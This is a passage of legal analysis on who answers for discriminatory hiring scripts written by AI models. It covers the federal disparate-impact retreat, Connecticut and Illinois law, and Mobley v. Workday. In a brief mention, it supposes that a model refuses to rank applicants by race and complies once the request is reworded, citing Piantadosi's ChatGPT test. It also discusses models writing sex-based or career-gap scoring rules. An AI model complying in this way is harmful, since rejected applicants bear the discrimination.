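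The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for the first kind of study, 19 for the second and 25 for the third. It objects that Title VII requires nothing so elaborate and that ordinary employers cannot understand the instructions. It also objects that the Guidelines make the employer trace the cause of a disparity, a task the statute gives to the applicant. An employer whose procedure has no adverse impact needs no study, but the Office points out that the employer may have to sort its applicants by race and sex to find out.

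The complaint about complexity is fair, at least for small firms. A recruiter who had a model write a ranking script in an afternoon won't produce 34 items of documentation, and a firm with a few dozen employees has too little data for a convincing study. But under the Office's reading, the firm would hardly have to check anything. It could defend the ten-point deduction by saying, plausibly, that skills fade, without looking at whether the people it had hired after long employment gaps did worse.

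### The federal retreat since 2025

The change in enforcement began well before the June opinion. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its guidance on how disparate-impact law applies to hiring algorithms. That April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. In a passage the Justice Department quotes, Trump objected that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the department and the EEOC to stop using disparate-impact theory. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges.

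In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. It could do this by regulation because Congress never wrote disparate impact into Title VI. But Title VII's disparate impact provision, section 703(k), is part of the statute, so only Congress can repeal it.

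The EEOC has also moved to stop collecting data that would reveal a disparity. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that the requirement might promote discrimination. The law firm Seyfarth reports that Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as useful in disparate-impact cases and that Lucas replied by citing the June opinion. In October the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records (Colvin 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

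The Uniform Guidelines are still in force but may not be for long. The EEOC's July 2026 agenda projected that a final rule rescinding its interpretive guidelines would be issued in November and take effect in January 2027. The agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review by 20 October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule had appeared by early December. A separate proposal, which must first go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analyzed by race, sex and ethnicity.

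Several agencies adopted the Guidelines together, and the EEOC can withdraw only its own copy. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC says in its summary of the plan that other agencies may go on applying theirs. One of them, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), says it has already removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules because of the June opinion.

Rescinding the Guidelines could leave some employers worse off. Ogletree points out that employers would lose an accepted method of proving that a test is job-related but would still face liability. Courts might continue to apply the same principles, so the firm advises employers to keep their validation records.

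### What still binds employers

The June opinion does not bind courts. According to the law firm Reed Smith, private suits under *Griggs* and section 703(k) can go on as before, and state officials in California and New York continue to enforce their own disparate-impact rules. A later administration could also withdraw the opinion and revive the old enforcement policy. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that many decisions employers make now are unlikely to reach court before President Trump's term ends.

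These replies show that the law has not changed, but the loss of federal enforcement still matters for code that only the employer has seen. An EEOC investigator can demand a company's records before anyone goes to court. A rejected applicant cannot, and may not know that a script exists, let alone that it deducts points for career gaps. Employers may also be checking their own hiring less closely. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that in recent years fewer new clients had asked for broad audits of their employment practices.

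### The three scripts on this view

The bonus script remains unlawful because it treats men and women differently, which is what the Office says Title VII forbids. Even if a court decided that unread code showed no intent, the applicant's disparate impact claim would probably survive, because the Office would still impose liability for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. Federal officials might act more eagerly against a script that gave the extra points to women, because Lucas has encouraged white men to bring claims over diversity programmes.

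The trained script also remains unlawful as long as it includes an `is_male` column. If someone replaces that column with career gaps and other proxies, an applicant has much weaker grounds for a claim. The Office says she must identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, and its account of causation does not mention the exception in section 703(k) for processes whose parts can't be separated.

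The gap script largely escapes federal enforcement. Under current law, the employer would still have to prove in court that the deduction is job-related. Even on the Office's reading, an applicant might win if the firm's records showed that people hired after long gaps worked just as well. The employer could then remove the deduction without losing anything, and the Office accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can point to a hidden motive. But the applicant would first need to obtain the records.

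The theory works less well when no person chose the rule. If a manager insists on a pointless requirement that keeps women out, we can reasonably suspect that this was the purpose. If a general-purpose model adds the deduction and a recruiter runs the script without reading it, there may be no motive, yet the women it rejects are no better off than if a prejudiced manager had rejected them. On the Office's reading, nobody would then be responsible under Title VII, at least until someone at the firm learned of the effect and kept the rule anyway. In *Griggs*, the Court said that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices and not simply at the motives behind them. This counts against the reply supporters could make, that Title VII concerns discrimination and not careless use of software.

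The Office of Legal Counsel left age out of its analysis because age classifications, unlike racial ones, are not constitutionally suspect. If a script disadvantages older applicants through a neutral rule, such as a cap on years of experience, their claims under the age statute are the same as they were before June 2026.

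## The view that the employer who runs the code answers for it

An applicant rejected because of one of the three scripts will normally sue the employer, whichever theory of discrimination she relies on. Many lawyers think the employer should be responsible. On this view, the model developer supplied a general tool and the recruiter typed a request, but the employer used the result to reject applicants.

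The employer can also do things that none of the other parties can. It decides what the job requires, so it is best able to judge whether a six-month career gap matters. It can test the script on past applicants and discard it if the results look bad. The bonus script harms nobody until an employer acts on its scores. Some legal scholars also cite an experiment in which removing bias from inside a model in one setting did not carry over well to others, which suggests that the party who knows the setting should do the checking.

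Supporters also argue that liability for discriminatory code gives employers a reason to test it, whereas an employer that could blame the model would be better off not checking.

### Why delegating a step does not remove liability

Title VII makes no exception for selection methods that someone else devised. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the company's aptitude tests, the Wonderlic Personnel Test and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, were commercial products.

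*Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) is closer to the bonus script, because an outside party wrote a formula that used sex and the employer was liable for adopting it. Arizona offered its employees a retirement plan run by insurance companies that the state had selected. Every company used separate life-expectancy tables for men and women, so a woman who had saved as much as a man got a smaller monthly pension. The state pointed out that no insurer offered equal terms, but the Supreme Court held that this did not excuse it, because it had chosen the companies and was responsible for the terms on which it employed people. Arizona knew what was in the tables, however, so *Norris* does not settle whether an employer that never read its script has treated anyone differently "because of" sex.

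In May 2023 the EEOC issued guidance that applied the same principle to software. *New EEOC Guidance Clarifies Employer Responsibility for Discrimination in AI Employment Tools* (2023), by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the guidance treated employers as generally liable for the results of the selection tools they use. This could hold "even if the test was developed by an outside vendor", according to the passage SHRM quotes. The agency withdrew the guidance in January 2025, but the guidance had only interpreted Title VII, and the Supreme Court's decisions still bind employers.

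It is easier to hold the employer responsible for the recruiter's script than for a test it bought. A company can act only through its staff, so when the recruiter runs the script as part of her job, the company has run it.

### Connecticut's rule that the tool is no defence

Connecticut has written this principle into its discrimination statute. Under Section 13 of Senate Bill 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an employer's use of automated employment-related decision technology "shall not be a defense against a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice". Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on 27 May 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026). Section 13 has been in force since 1 October 2026.

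The applicant still has to prove discrimination. But the new sentence should help her against an employer that never opened the bonus script, since an employer that claims it had no motive is in effect saying that the tool favoured men and the firm did not. The sentence appears only in the paragraph on employers, though the next paragraph, on employment agencies, doesn't offer agencies that defence either.

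The definition covers home-made code. It includes technology that "processes personal data and uses computation to generate any output", such as a score or ranking, if the output is a substantial factor in an employment decision. All three scripts qualify. The act exempts spreadsheets and calculators only to the extent that they do not materially influence such a decision, so a ranking formula typed into a spreadsheet would also count.

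Section 13 also provides that the state's human-rights commission or a court "may consider evidence of anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", including how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes such testing as a mitigating factor, but it could also hurt an employer who ignores the results. Suppose an employer tries the gap script on old applications and finds an impact ratio of 0.625. Removing the deduction would give it useful evidence of good faith, while doing nothing would leave proof that it knew about the disparity. Connecticut does not require the test, whereas New York City requires a bias audit for some hiring tools.

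Separate duties apply to tools in use from 1 October 2027. Before making a decision, the deployer must tell the applicant in writing that it uses such a tool, what kinds of personal data the tool analyses and how it assesses them. This would help a rejected applicant who doesn't know that a script exists. An employer using the gap script would have to mention employment history and explain how the script uses it, unless the employer could claim that the rule was a trade secret. The notice must also give the tool's trade name, which a quickly written script doesn't have. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these notice duties.

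### Illinois, effects and zip codes

Illinois House Bill 3773, enacted as *Public Act 103-0804*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids employers from using AI in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions if the AI "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" based on a protected class. Employers must also give notice that they are using AI for these purposes. The law covers firms that employ at least one person for 20 or more weeks of the year, including many that are too small for Title VII to cover.

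The Illinois law fits the recruiter's scripts less neatly than Connecticut's does. Illinois defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The trained script arguably does this, because it learns its weights from past decisions, but the bonus and gap scripts only add and subtract points. An applicant could answer that the employer used AI earlier, when it had a general-purpose model write the rule, and that the definition expressly includes generative AI. That seems the better reading, because otherwise an employer could avoid the law by asking a model for a scoring formula instead of a decision on each applicant, but the wording leaves room for doubt. The law also refers to discrimination against "employees", and the state's definition of that term includes apprenticeship applicants but not other job applicants.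 Still, a ban that covers recruitment and hiring would achieve little if it left job applicants out.

The same paragraph forbids an employer "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". Because many American cities remain racially segregated, a script that takes points off for certain zip codes may exclude far more Black applicants than white ones. As Seyfarth points out, the law does not ban every use of zip codes, and this clause does not mention other location data. A script that scored applicants by their distance from the office could therefore produce much the same ranking without breaching the clause.

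The law is less clear on whether the employer must intend the zip code to stand in for race. A statistician would call it a proxy whenever it tracks race closely. But the legislators wrote "has the effect" in the clause on AI and did not repeat it for zip codes, which suggests they may have meant only deliberate substitution. If so, a recruiter who screened by zip code only to find people with short commutes would not violate the zip code clause, though the effect of the screening might still violate the AI clause.

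A later statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0744*, will make the definition of AI less important when it takes effect on 1 June 2027, because it covers any hiring "criteria or methods" with a discriminatory effect, whoever or whatever produced them. The employer's defence and the applicant's reply follow section 703(k), except that an applicant who proposes a less discriminatory practice does not have to show that the employer refused to adopt it. The act also lists family responsibilities among the protected grounds, so a father who left work to care for his children could challenge the gap script too.

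Texas has taken a different course. According to Arnold & Porter, discrimination claims under its AI law require intent as well as an adverse outcome. That would make the law of little use against a gap script that nobody chose deliberately.

### Whether the person who typed the request is liable

The recruiter is not personally liable under Title VII. The leading case is *Miller v. Maxwell's International Inc* (1993), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Phyllis Miller, who worked at a restaurant, alleged that managers had harassed her, denied her promotion and fired her because of her sex and age. She settled with the company and pursued her claims against six individuals, including its chief executive and two general managers.

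Title VII defines "employer" to include any agent of the employer, so the managers were arguably employers too. The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in this argument but held that Congress had included agents only to make employers answer for what their staff do. It noted that Title VII exempts firms with fewer than 15 employees, partly to protect them from the cost of litigation, and found it "inconceivable" that Congress would protect small firms but let individual employees be held liable. Judge Fletcher warned in dissent that the ruling went further than necessary, because Congress had since allowed damages for intentional discrimination and might have meant individuals to pay them. The majority replied that Congress had limited those damages according to the employer's size and had set no limit for individuals.

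Other appeals courts took the same position. In 1995, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire cited Title VII decisions from four of them, along with one contrary ruling from the Fourth Circuit, which has since joined the majority. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied *Miller* in *Houhoulas v. California Department of Transportation Human Resources*, a suit against individual personnel staff, three of them hiring analysts. That decision sets no precedent, but the defendants had jobs much like the recruiter's.

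A recruiter who innocently asks for a ranking and gets the bonus script therefore faces little risk under federal law, although her employer may discipline her. The employer remains liable for what the script does.

Suppose instead that an employee asks the model to rank applicants by race. If the model refuses and the employee rewords the request until it complies, as Piantadosi did when he tested ChatGPT, the conversation will show that the employee knew what he was doing. The employer will usually be liable for disparate treatment even if the employee's managers knew nothing about it. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), which concerned bias against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor causes an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. Courts apply the same reasoning to Title VII. *Staub* left open whether the employer is liable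 when the biased person is an ordinary colleague, but an employer that lets a junior recruiter decide who gets an interview has made that recruiter the decision-maker. Under *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the employer's efforts to prevent discrimination could still protect it from punitive damages.

*Miller* would not fully protect this employee. Section 1981, a civil-rights statute from 1866, forbids intentional race discrimination in making contracts, including employment contracts. It applies to employers of any size, and several appeals courts allow suits under it against individuals. In *Smith v. Bray* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a personnel manager could be personally liable under section 1981 for causing her employer to retaliate against a worker, although the worker lost for lack of evidence. Section 1981 does not cover sex discrimination,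 so an employee who asked for men to be ranked above women would not face this claim.

He may be liable under state law in either case. Connecticut forbids "any person, whether an employer or an employee or not" from aiding, inciting or coercing a discriminatory employment practice. New York has a similar rule. *Employment Discrimination* (1996) reports that the federal appeals court there rejected personal liability under Title VII in *Tomka v. Seiler* but let a claim against an individual supervisor go ahead. The same article warned that supervisors in California were also at risk, but that state's highest court held in *Reno v. Baird* (1998) that they are not personally liable for discriminatory personnel decisions. Aiding ordinarily means helping knowingly, so an employee who asked for a ranking by race is at far greater risk under these rules than one who asked innocently.

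A freelancer who gets the script from a model and sells it to the firm is outside the employment relationship. The firm is still liable for running it, as Arizona was for using the insurers' tables. Because the freelancer has not refused to hire anybody, he normally faces a Title VII claim only if the firm gave him enough control over screening to make him its agent. But Connecticut's ban on aiding discrimination also covers outsiders. The state's 2026 act would also make him a "developer" if he does business there, because he developed the tool and contracted for its use in hiring. From October 2027, he must give the firm the information it needs for its notices to applicants. If the firm's recruiter gets the script from the model herself, the employer has both the developer's role and its own.

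### Can a small employer judge the code?

Critics object that this view places responsibility on firms that may have no programmers. A firm with 20 employees can get hiring code from a model in minutes but may be unable to read it.

The firm doesn't need to read the code to catch the worst rules. Someone can copy the applicants' spreadsheet, swap "male" and "female" throughout and run the script again. If anybody's score changes, the script uses sex. This test catches the bonus script, and it works on the trained script too as long as its weights stay fixed. It would be better still to keep sex out of the file the script receives and use it only to compare the results. The gap script would pass the swap test, and a small firm has too few applicants to learn much from comparing pass rates, so it would do better to list the columns that affect the score and ask whether it could defend each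 one to a rejected applicant.

Congress made some allowance for size by exempting firms with fewer than 15 employees and capping compensatory and punitive damages at $50,000 per claimant for employers with up to 100 employees, compared with $300,000 for those with more than 500. But back pay is not capped, and the Illinois law covers even the smallest firms. Supporters of deployer responsibility would reply that nobody has to use decision code, and that a firm that can't check a rule should not apply it to people. That argument is persuasive for the bonus script but less so for a subtle proxy, which a small employer may be unable to detect even though it is better placed than anyone else to try.

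Critics also say that an employer cannot fairly answer for a rule when nobody can see why the model chose it. This objection matters if the case depends on motive. In a disparate impact case, the employer has to show that a ten-point deduction relates to the job, and it can succeed or fail without knowing why the model chose ten points. Similarly, an employer that buys a validated test may not know why the publisher chose a particular question.

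A more serious weakness is that each employer sees only its own applicants. If the same model writes the same deduction for a thousand firms, each may have too few applicants to notice a pattern that the developer could find by testing the model. This is a reason to give the developer duties too, but it doesn't excuse the firm that rejected the applicant.

### What contracts can and cannot shift

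Title VII gives an employer that has paid an applicant no right to recover the money from whoever supplied the code. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), an airline that had underpaid its female cabin crew wanted the unions that had agreed to the pay scales to share the cost, and the Supreme Court refused. The employer therefore needs an indemnity, a contract in which the supplier promises to cover such losses, but even that may fail. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court stopped an apartment company from recovering its losses under disability and housing law from its architect, because an owner that could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to comply.

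Suppliers often ask the employer to indemnify them. One expert told SHRM that sellers of AI hiring tools usually don't disclose their testing methods and want the employer to bear all the risk of adverse impact.

Model developers' standard terms can leave the employer with even less. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to check the model's output before relying on it and limited its own liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A recruiter on a $20-a-month subscription could recover at most $240. Business customers also had to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from their use of the service. In November 2023, OpenAI promised to cover some paying customers' legal costs, but only for copyright claims.

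None of this binds the applicant, who signed neither contract and can still sue the employer for the full amount. Even if the employer has a strong claim against a freelancer, the freelancer may not have the money to pay it.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's new AI law, SB 26-189, will void any contract term that indemnifies a party for its own discriminatory use of a covered decision tool, according to Arnold & Porter. An employer there could not make a freelancer pay for the employer's own use of the gap script. The law also divides fault between developers and deployers according to their share of responsibility. The Federal Trade Commission has suggested that federal law may override the Colorado law.

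## The view that a vendor making the decision shares the liability

A vendor of screening software usually knows more than its customers about how the software works and what it does across many employers. Some lawyers therefore think a vendor whose product helps decide who gets an interview should be liable alongside the employer, so a rejected applicant could sue either or both.

A federal judge in San Francisco accepted this theory in 2024 in *Mobley v. Workday*. The case has not reached trial, and nobody has yet proved that Workday's software discriminated. The rulings so far mostly decide which claims may continue, assuming the plaintiffs' account is true.

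### What Derek Mobley alleged

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's hiring platform, and was rejected every time. One job had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing for that company. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m., which suggests that no person read his application.

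Mobley's résumé showed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and he argues that software can infer race and age from such details. Many employers also required him to take assessments or personality tests, on which he says people with depression tend to do worse.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer as a defendant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that discrimination law covered Workday. He then filed a more detailed complaint.

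### The ruling that a vendor can be an agent

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main part of the new complaint proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated to it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

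Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had already applied this rule to outside administrators. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982), for example, a company that ran a retirement plan paid men more than women based on mortality tables, and the court held it liable as the employer's agent. Lin reasoned that the company should still have been liable if it had sold the employer an automated system that made the same calculations. On this view, the vendor's liability depends on the job the employer handed over, regardless of whether a person or a program does it.

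Workday relied on *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit decision that protects individual employees from Title VII suits. Lin found that Workday had raised the argument too late and that it failed anyway. *Miller* concerned individuals with limited resources, whose employers already had good reason to control their conduct. Workday is a large company, and nobody had alleged that its customers tightly controlled its software.

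At the hearing, Lin asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that nobody would be liable for it unless the applicants could sue the vendor. This is a good argument for holding vendors liable, but it applies only when the vendor knows what its tool does. If neither the vendor nor the employer knew, applicants would probably have to rely on disparate impact claims against both.

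Lin reasoned that the maker of a spreadsheet program is not an agent when an employer uses the program to sort people by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty, because "the spreadsheet is not participating in the determination of which employees to hire." Workday's software, as Mobley described it, was recommending some candidates and rejecting others, "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth."

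On this view, a vendor's liability for a career-gap deduction depends on whether the vendor or its customer makes the decision. If a recruiter tells a hiring platform to drop everyone with a gap of more than six months, the vendor is in the same position as the spreadsheet company. If the vendor's own model has learned to mark down people with gaps, and customers let it decide who advances, the vendor is in the position Mobley says Workday is in.

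### The claims that failed

Mobley also argued that Workday was an employment agency, which the law defines as a business that regularly procures workers for employers or jobs for workers. Lin read "procure" to mean finding people, and Mobley had found the jobs himself before reaching Workday's platform. She dismissed this theory without allowing him to amend it. Fetch, a Workday feature later added to the case, brings past applicants to recruiters' attention, which is closer to finding workers.

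The judge also dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims. Mobley had argued that Workday was aware of its tools' effects, but under Ninth Circuit precedent, an employer's knowledge that a policy will hurt a group does not by itself prove intent. He can ask to revive these claims if he finds evidence of intent in Workday's records.

The disparate-impact claims survived. Workday objected that Mobley had not identified a specific practice or shown a disparity, since its tools varied by customer. Lin answered that Workday was the common factor in more than 100 rejections across many industries. This reasoning overcomes a problem with suing employers one at a time, which is that no single company would have seen more than a few of Mobley's applications. But Mobley still has to show that the software caused the rejections and that it disadvantages a protected group.

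### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to invite others to join his age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) created a provisional "collective", a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

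The collective includes anyone whose application Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened, if the result was not a recommendation to hire and either reached the employer or was an automatic rejection. Lin again excluded people whom an employer had screened using only its own criteria, and again compared software used that way to a spreadsheet.

Workday argued that the collective had no members because its software did not recommend anyone. But one tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that a "low" score could count as denying a recommendation, and left the two sides to work out which scores should count. She also thought it was enough for the AI to take part in the decision, even if, as Workday maintained, the employer had to be involved in any rejection.

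The case has become known for the figure of 1.1 billion, Workday's own rough estimate of the number of applications employers had rejected through its platform. The estimate, which Workday offered as a reason not to send notices, included applicants under 40 and applicants the AI never scored. Lin replied that the figure did not account for the limits on membership, and that a large number of alleged victims is no reason to keep them uninformed. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

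At this stage Mobley needed little more than plausible allegations. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. Lin put off deciding that dispute until both sides had gathered evidence.

### The 2026 rulings on applicants and on California law

Workday next argued that the age statute does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as the federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta had held. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. According to the trade publication HR Dive (2026), Workday relied partly on Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants, and Lin noted that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments.

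Workday also invoked *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Lin replied that the 2017 California decision in favour of applicants had not depended on deference. Courts may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and the EEOC's long-held view that the statute protects applicants persuaded her. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing suspected that Workday's strategy was to fight everything and delay. That seems unfair on this point, because two appeals courts had reached Workday's conclusion. Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

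The March ruling also dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff who had survived cancer and has asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could have disadvantaged her. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday's tools use employment gaps and patterns of medical leave, which often reflect illness, and Lin let the claim proceed in June. The gap script does something similar to what the plaintiffs allege. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or even identify traits such as race, age and disability, but a tool can penalise a long absence without identifying the illness behind it.

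The June ruling also settled, for now, whether the plaintiffs could sue under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Mobley had tried this in 2024 by accusing Workday of aiding its customers' discrimination. That claim failed because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew about the discrimination. The plaintiffs now argued that Workday was directly liable, and Workday answered that an agent's liability must depend on its customers' liability.

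Lin rejected Workday's argument because of *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), a case about a company that medically screened job applicants for employers. The California Supreme Court held that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable when it acts as an employer's agent in activities that the state's act regulates. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday is therefore responsible for its own conduct and its liability does not derive from its customers'.

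The ruling could help applicants outside California. Workday has its headquarters in the state, and the plaintiffs allege that it designs and runs its screening tools there. Lin held that California law can apply to conduct in the state even if the rejected applicant lived elsewhere.

### Workday's attempt to break up the case

*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that by September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking to sue as a class, which could include people who had not signed up. On 10 November Workday opposed this request and asked Lin to dissolve the age collective, in filings that Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Lin has not ruled on either request and will hear both on 9 March 2027.

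Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. On that argument, whether Workday acted as an agent would depend on how each employer filled each job. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000 people who joined.

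Workday's most damaging claim may be that the evidence it handed over contains no data on applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Workday says the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin expected graduation years and work histories to serve as substitutes for age. Unless the plaintiffs find such a substitute, they will struggle to prove that the software puts older applicants at a disadvantage.

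Workday also makes a weaker argument, pointing out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end that way with or without AI. It would be more useful to compare how older applicants do relative to younger ones when the features are on and when they are off.

If Lin dissolves the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, which few could afford. Whichever way she decides, the decision would not overturn her ruling that a vendor can be an agent or establish that Workday discriminated.

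### Chang's case for the common law

The EEOC supported Mobley in a brief in April 2024, but it has since withdrawn its guidance on hiring algorithms. Workday's supporters might argue that the agent theory no longer holds without the guidance, especially after *Loper Bright*. Chang argues in a September 2026 essay that the theory never depended on the EEOC.

The argument starts with the word "agent", which Title VII does not define. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled meaning in common law (the law built up through judges' decisions), courts should presume that Congress intended that meaning. "Agent" is such a term. *Loper Bright* requires judges to find a statute's best meaning for themselves, which Chang thinks strengthens the theory.

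Chang takes the common-law meaning from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. An agency relationship has four elements:

1. The principal, here the employer, shows that it wants the agent to act for it.
2. The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
3. The agent is subject to the principal's control.
4. The agent agrees, or performs the service.

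An employer that signs a contract with a screening company and sends it job postings easily satisfies the first two parts of the definition, and the company satisfies the last by screening the applicants. It would not be unusual for courts to apply this definition. In two 1998 cases, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court used an earlier Restatement to decide when employers are liable under Title VII for sexual harassment by supervisors.

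Chang argues persuasively that the end of deference does not defeat the theory. But Lin's 2024 order relied on the appeals court decisions about delegated functions, not the Restatement's four elements. Those decisions focus much more on what the employer handed over than on control. Chang's foundation for the theory is better suited to a Supreme Court that interprets statutes by their text, but it also means plaintiffs must prove an element that Lin did not require.

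### Can an employer control what it cannot inspect?

Employers that use a vendor's screening software often cannot see its rules or watch it apply them. If they do not control the vendor, it looks like an independent business selling a service, which would put it outside Title VII's definition of an employer. Lin's reasoning is in tension with the Restatement, which requires some control, because she distinguished Workday from the managers in *Miller* partly on the ground that its customers did not tightly control its tools.

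Agency may require only a little control. Chang cites a 2020 decision of the federal appeals court in Denver, *Alfaro-Huitron v. Cervantes Agribusiness*, which distinguished the minimal control that makes someone an agent from the much closer control that makes someone an employee. Under the Restatement, a principal who never uses a right of control still has it, and a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control the agent's professional judgement. Lawyers are an example, since clients rarely supervise their legal reasoning.

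Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion." The employer keeps a general right of control while the vendor makes the moment-to-moment decisions. The employer can cancel the contract, switch features off, change their settings, audit the results or overrule the software on a particular applicant.

Some of these powers are weak evidence that the vendor is the employer's agent. Any customer can cancel a contract, and a firm's freedom to change electricity supplier does not make the supplier its agent. The power to change the settings or overrule a result is closer to a principal's right, under the Restatement, to give instructions as the work goes on. But an employer that does not know the software penalises career gaps cannot tell it to stop, whereas a client can at least ask a lawyer to explain their work.

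The problem is worst where a vendor seems most responsible. When software rejects someone within an hour in the middle of the night, the employer has delegated the whole decision and has no practical chance to overrule it. If courts required actual control, a vendor could reduce its liability by making its product more opaque. This is a strong reason for courts to accept a general right of control as enough, or to keep considering only what the employer delegated, as Lin did.

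In its November filings, Workday stresses that customers configure the features and make the final choice. This weakens the claim that customers delegated hiring to Workday. But it also suggests that customers control the software, which could help the plaintiffs with the element they would find hardest to prove under the Restatement.

California has largely avoided the question. Its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define an agent as anyone who performs for an employer "a function traditionally exercised by the employer", even if software does some or all of the work. The passage Chang quotes does not mention control. This definition brings vendors under the state's discrimination law, while the regulations' testing and record-keeping rules do not.

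Chang treats the regulations, Lin's rulings and the plaintiffs' latest complaint as three independent sources for the same answer. They are hardly independent, since California finalised its definition after Lin's 2024 ruling and the plaintiffs' lawyers had good reason to match their complaint to it. California's definition also does not bind a federal court interpreting Title VII.

### How much the software decides

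Chang proposes separating agents from suppliers of tools by asking how much "decisional weight" the vendor's product carries, meaning how far its output determines what happens to an applicant.

| What the company supplies | What happens to the applicant | Is the company an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that rejects people automatically | Nobody at the employer sees the application | Yes |
| Recommendations that recruiters almost always follow | A recruiter formally decides, but the score settles it | Yes |
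| Recommendations that recruiters treat as one input | A recruiter weighs the whole application | No |
| A database of candidates with no scores or filters | A recruiter searches and chooses | No |
| An open-weight model that the employer runs itself | The employer's own system decides | No |

Recommendation tools are the hardest to classify. Suppose a vendor's software ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter opens only the top 20 applications. The software has not formally rejected the other 180, but nobody read their applications because of its ranking. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent here, citing *Teal* and *Staub* to show that later steps in the process need not excuse an earlier discriminatory one.

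An applicant who has just filed a lawsuit cannot see how recruiters use the rankings. Chang suggests pointing to advertisements in which the vendor promises to cut screening time, or to statistics showing that people below a certain score never get interviews. The statistics would be much better evidence, because the software could save recruiters time by arranging applications neatly even if they ignored its scores.

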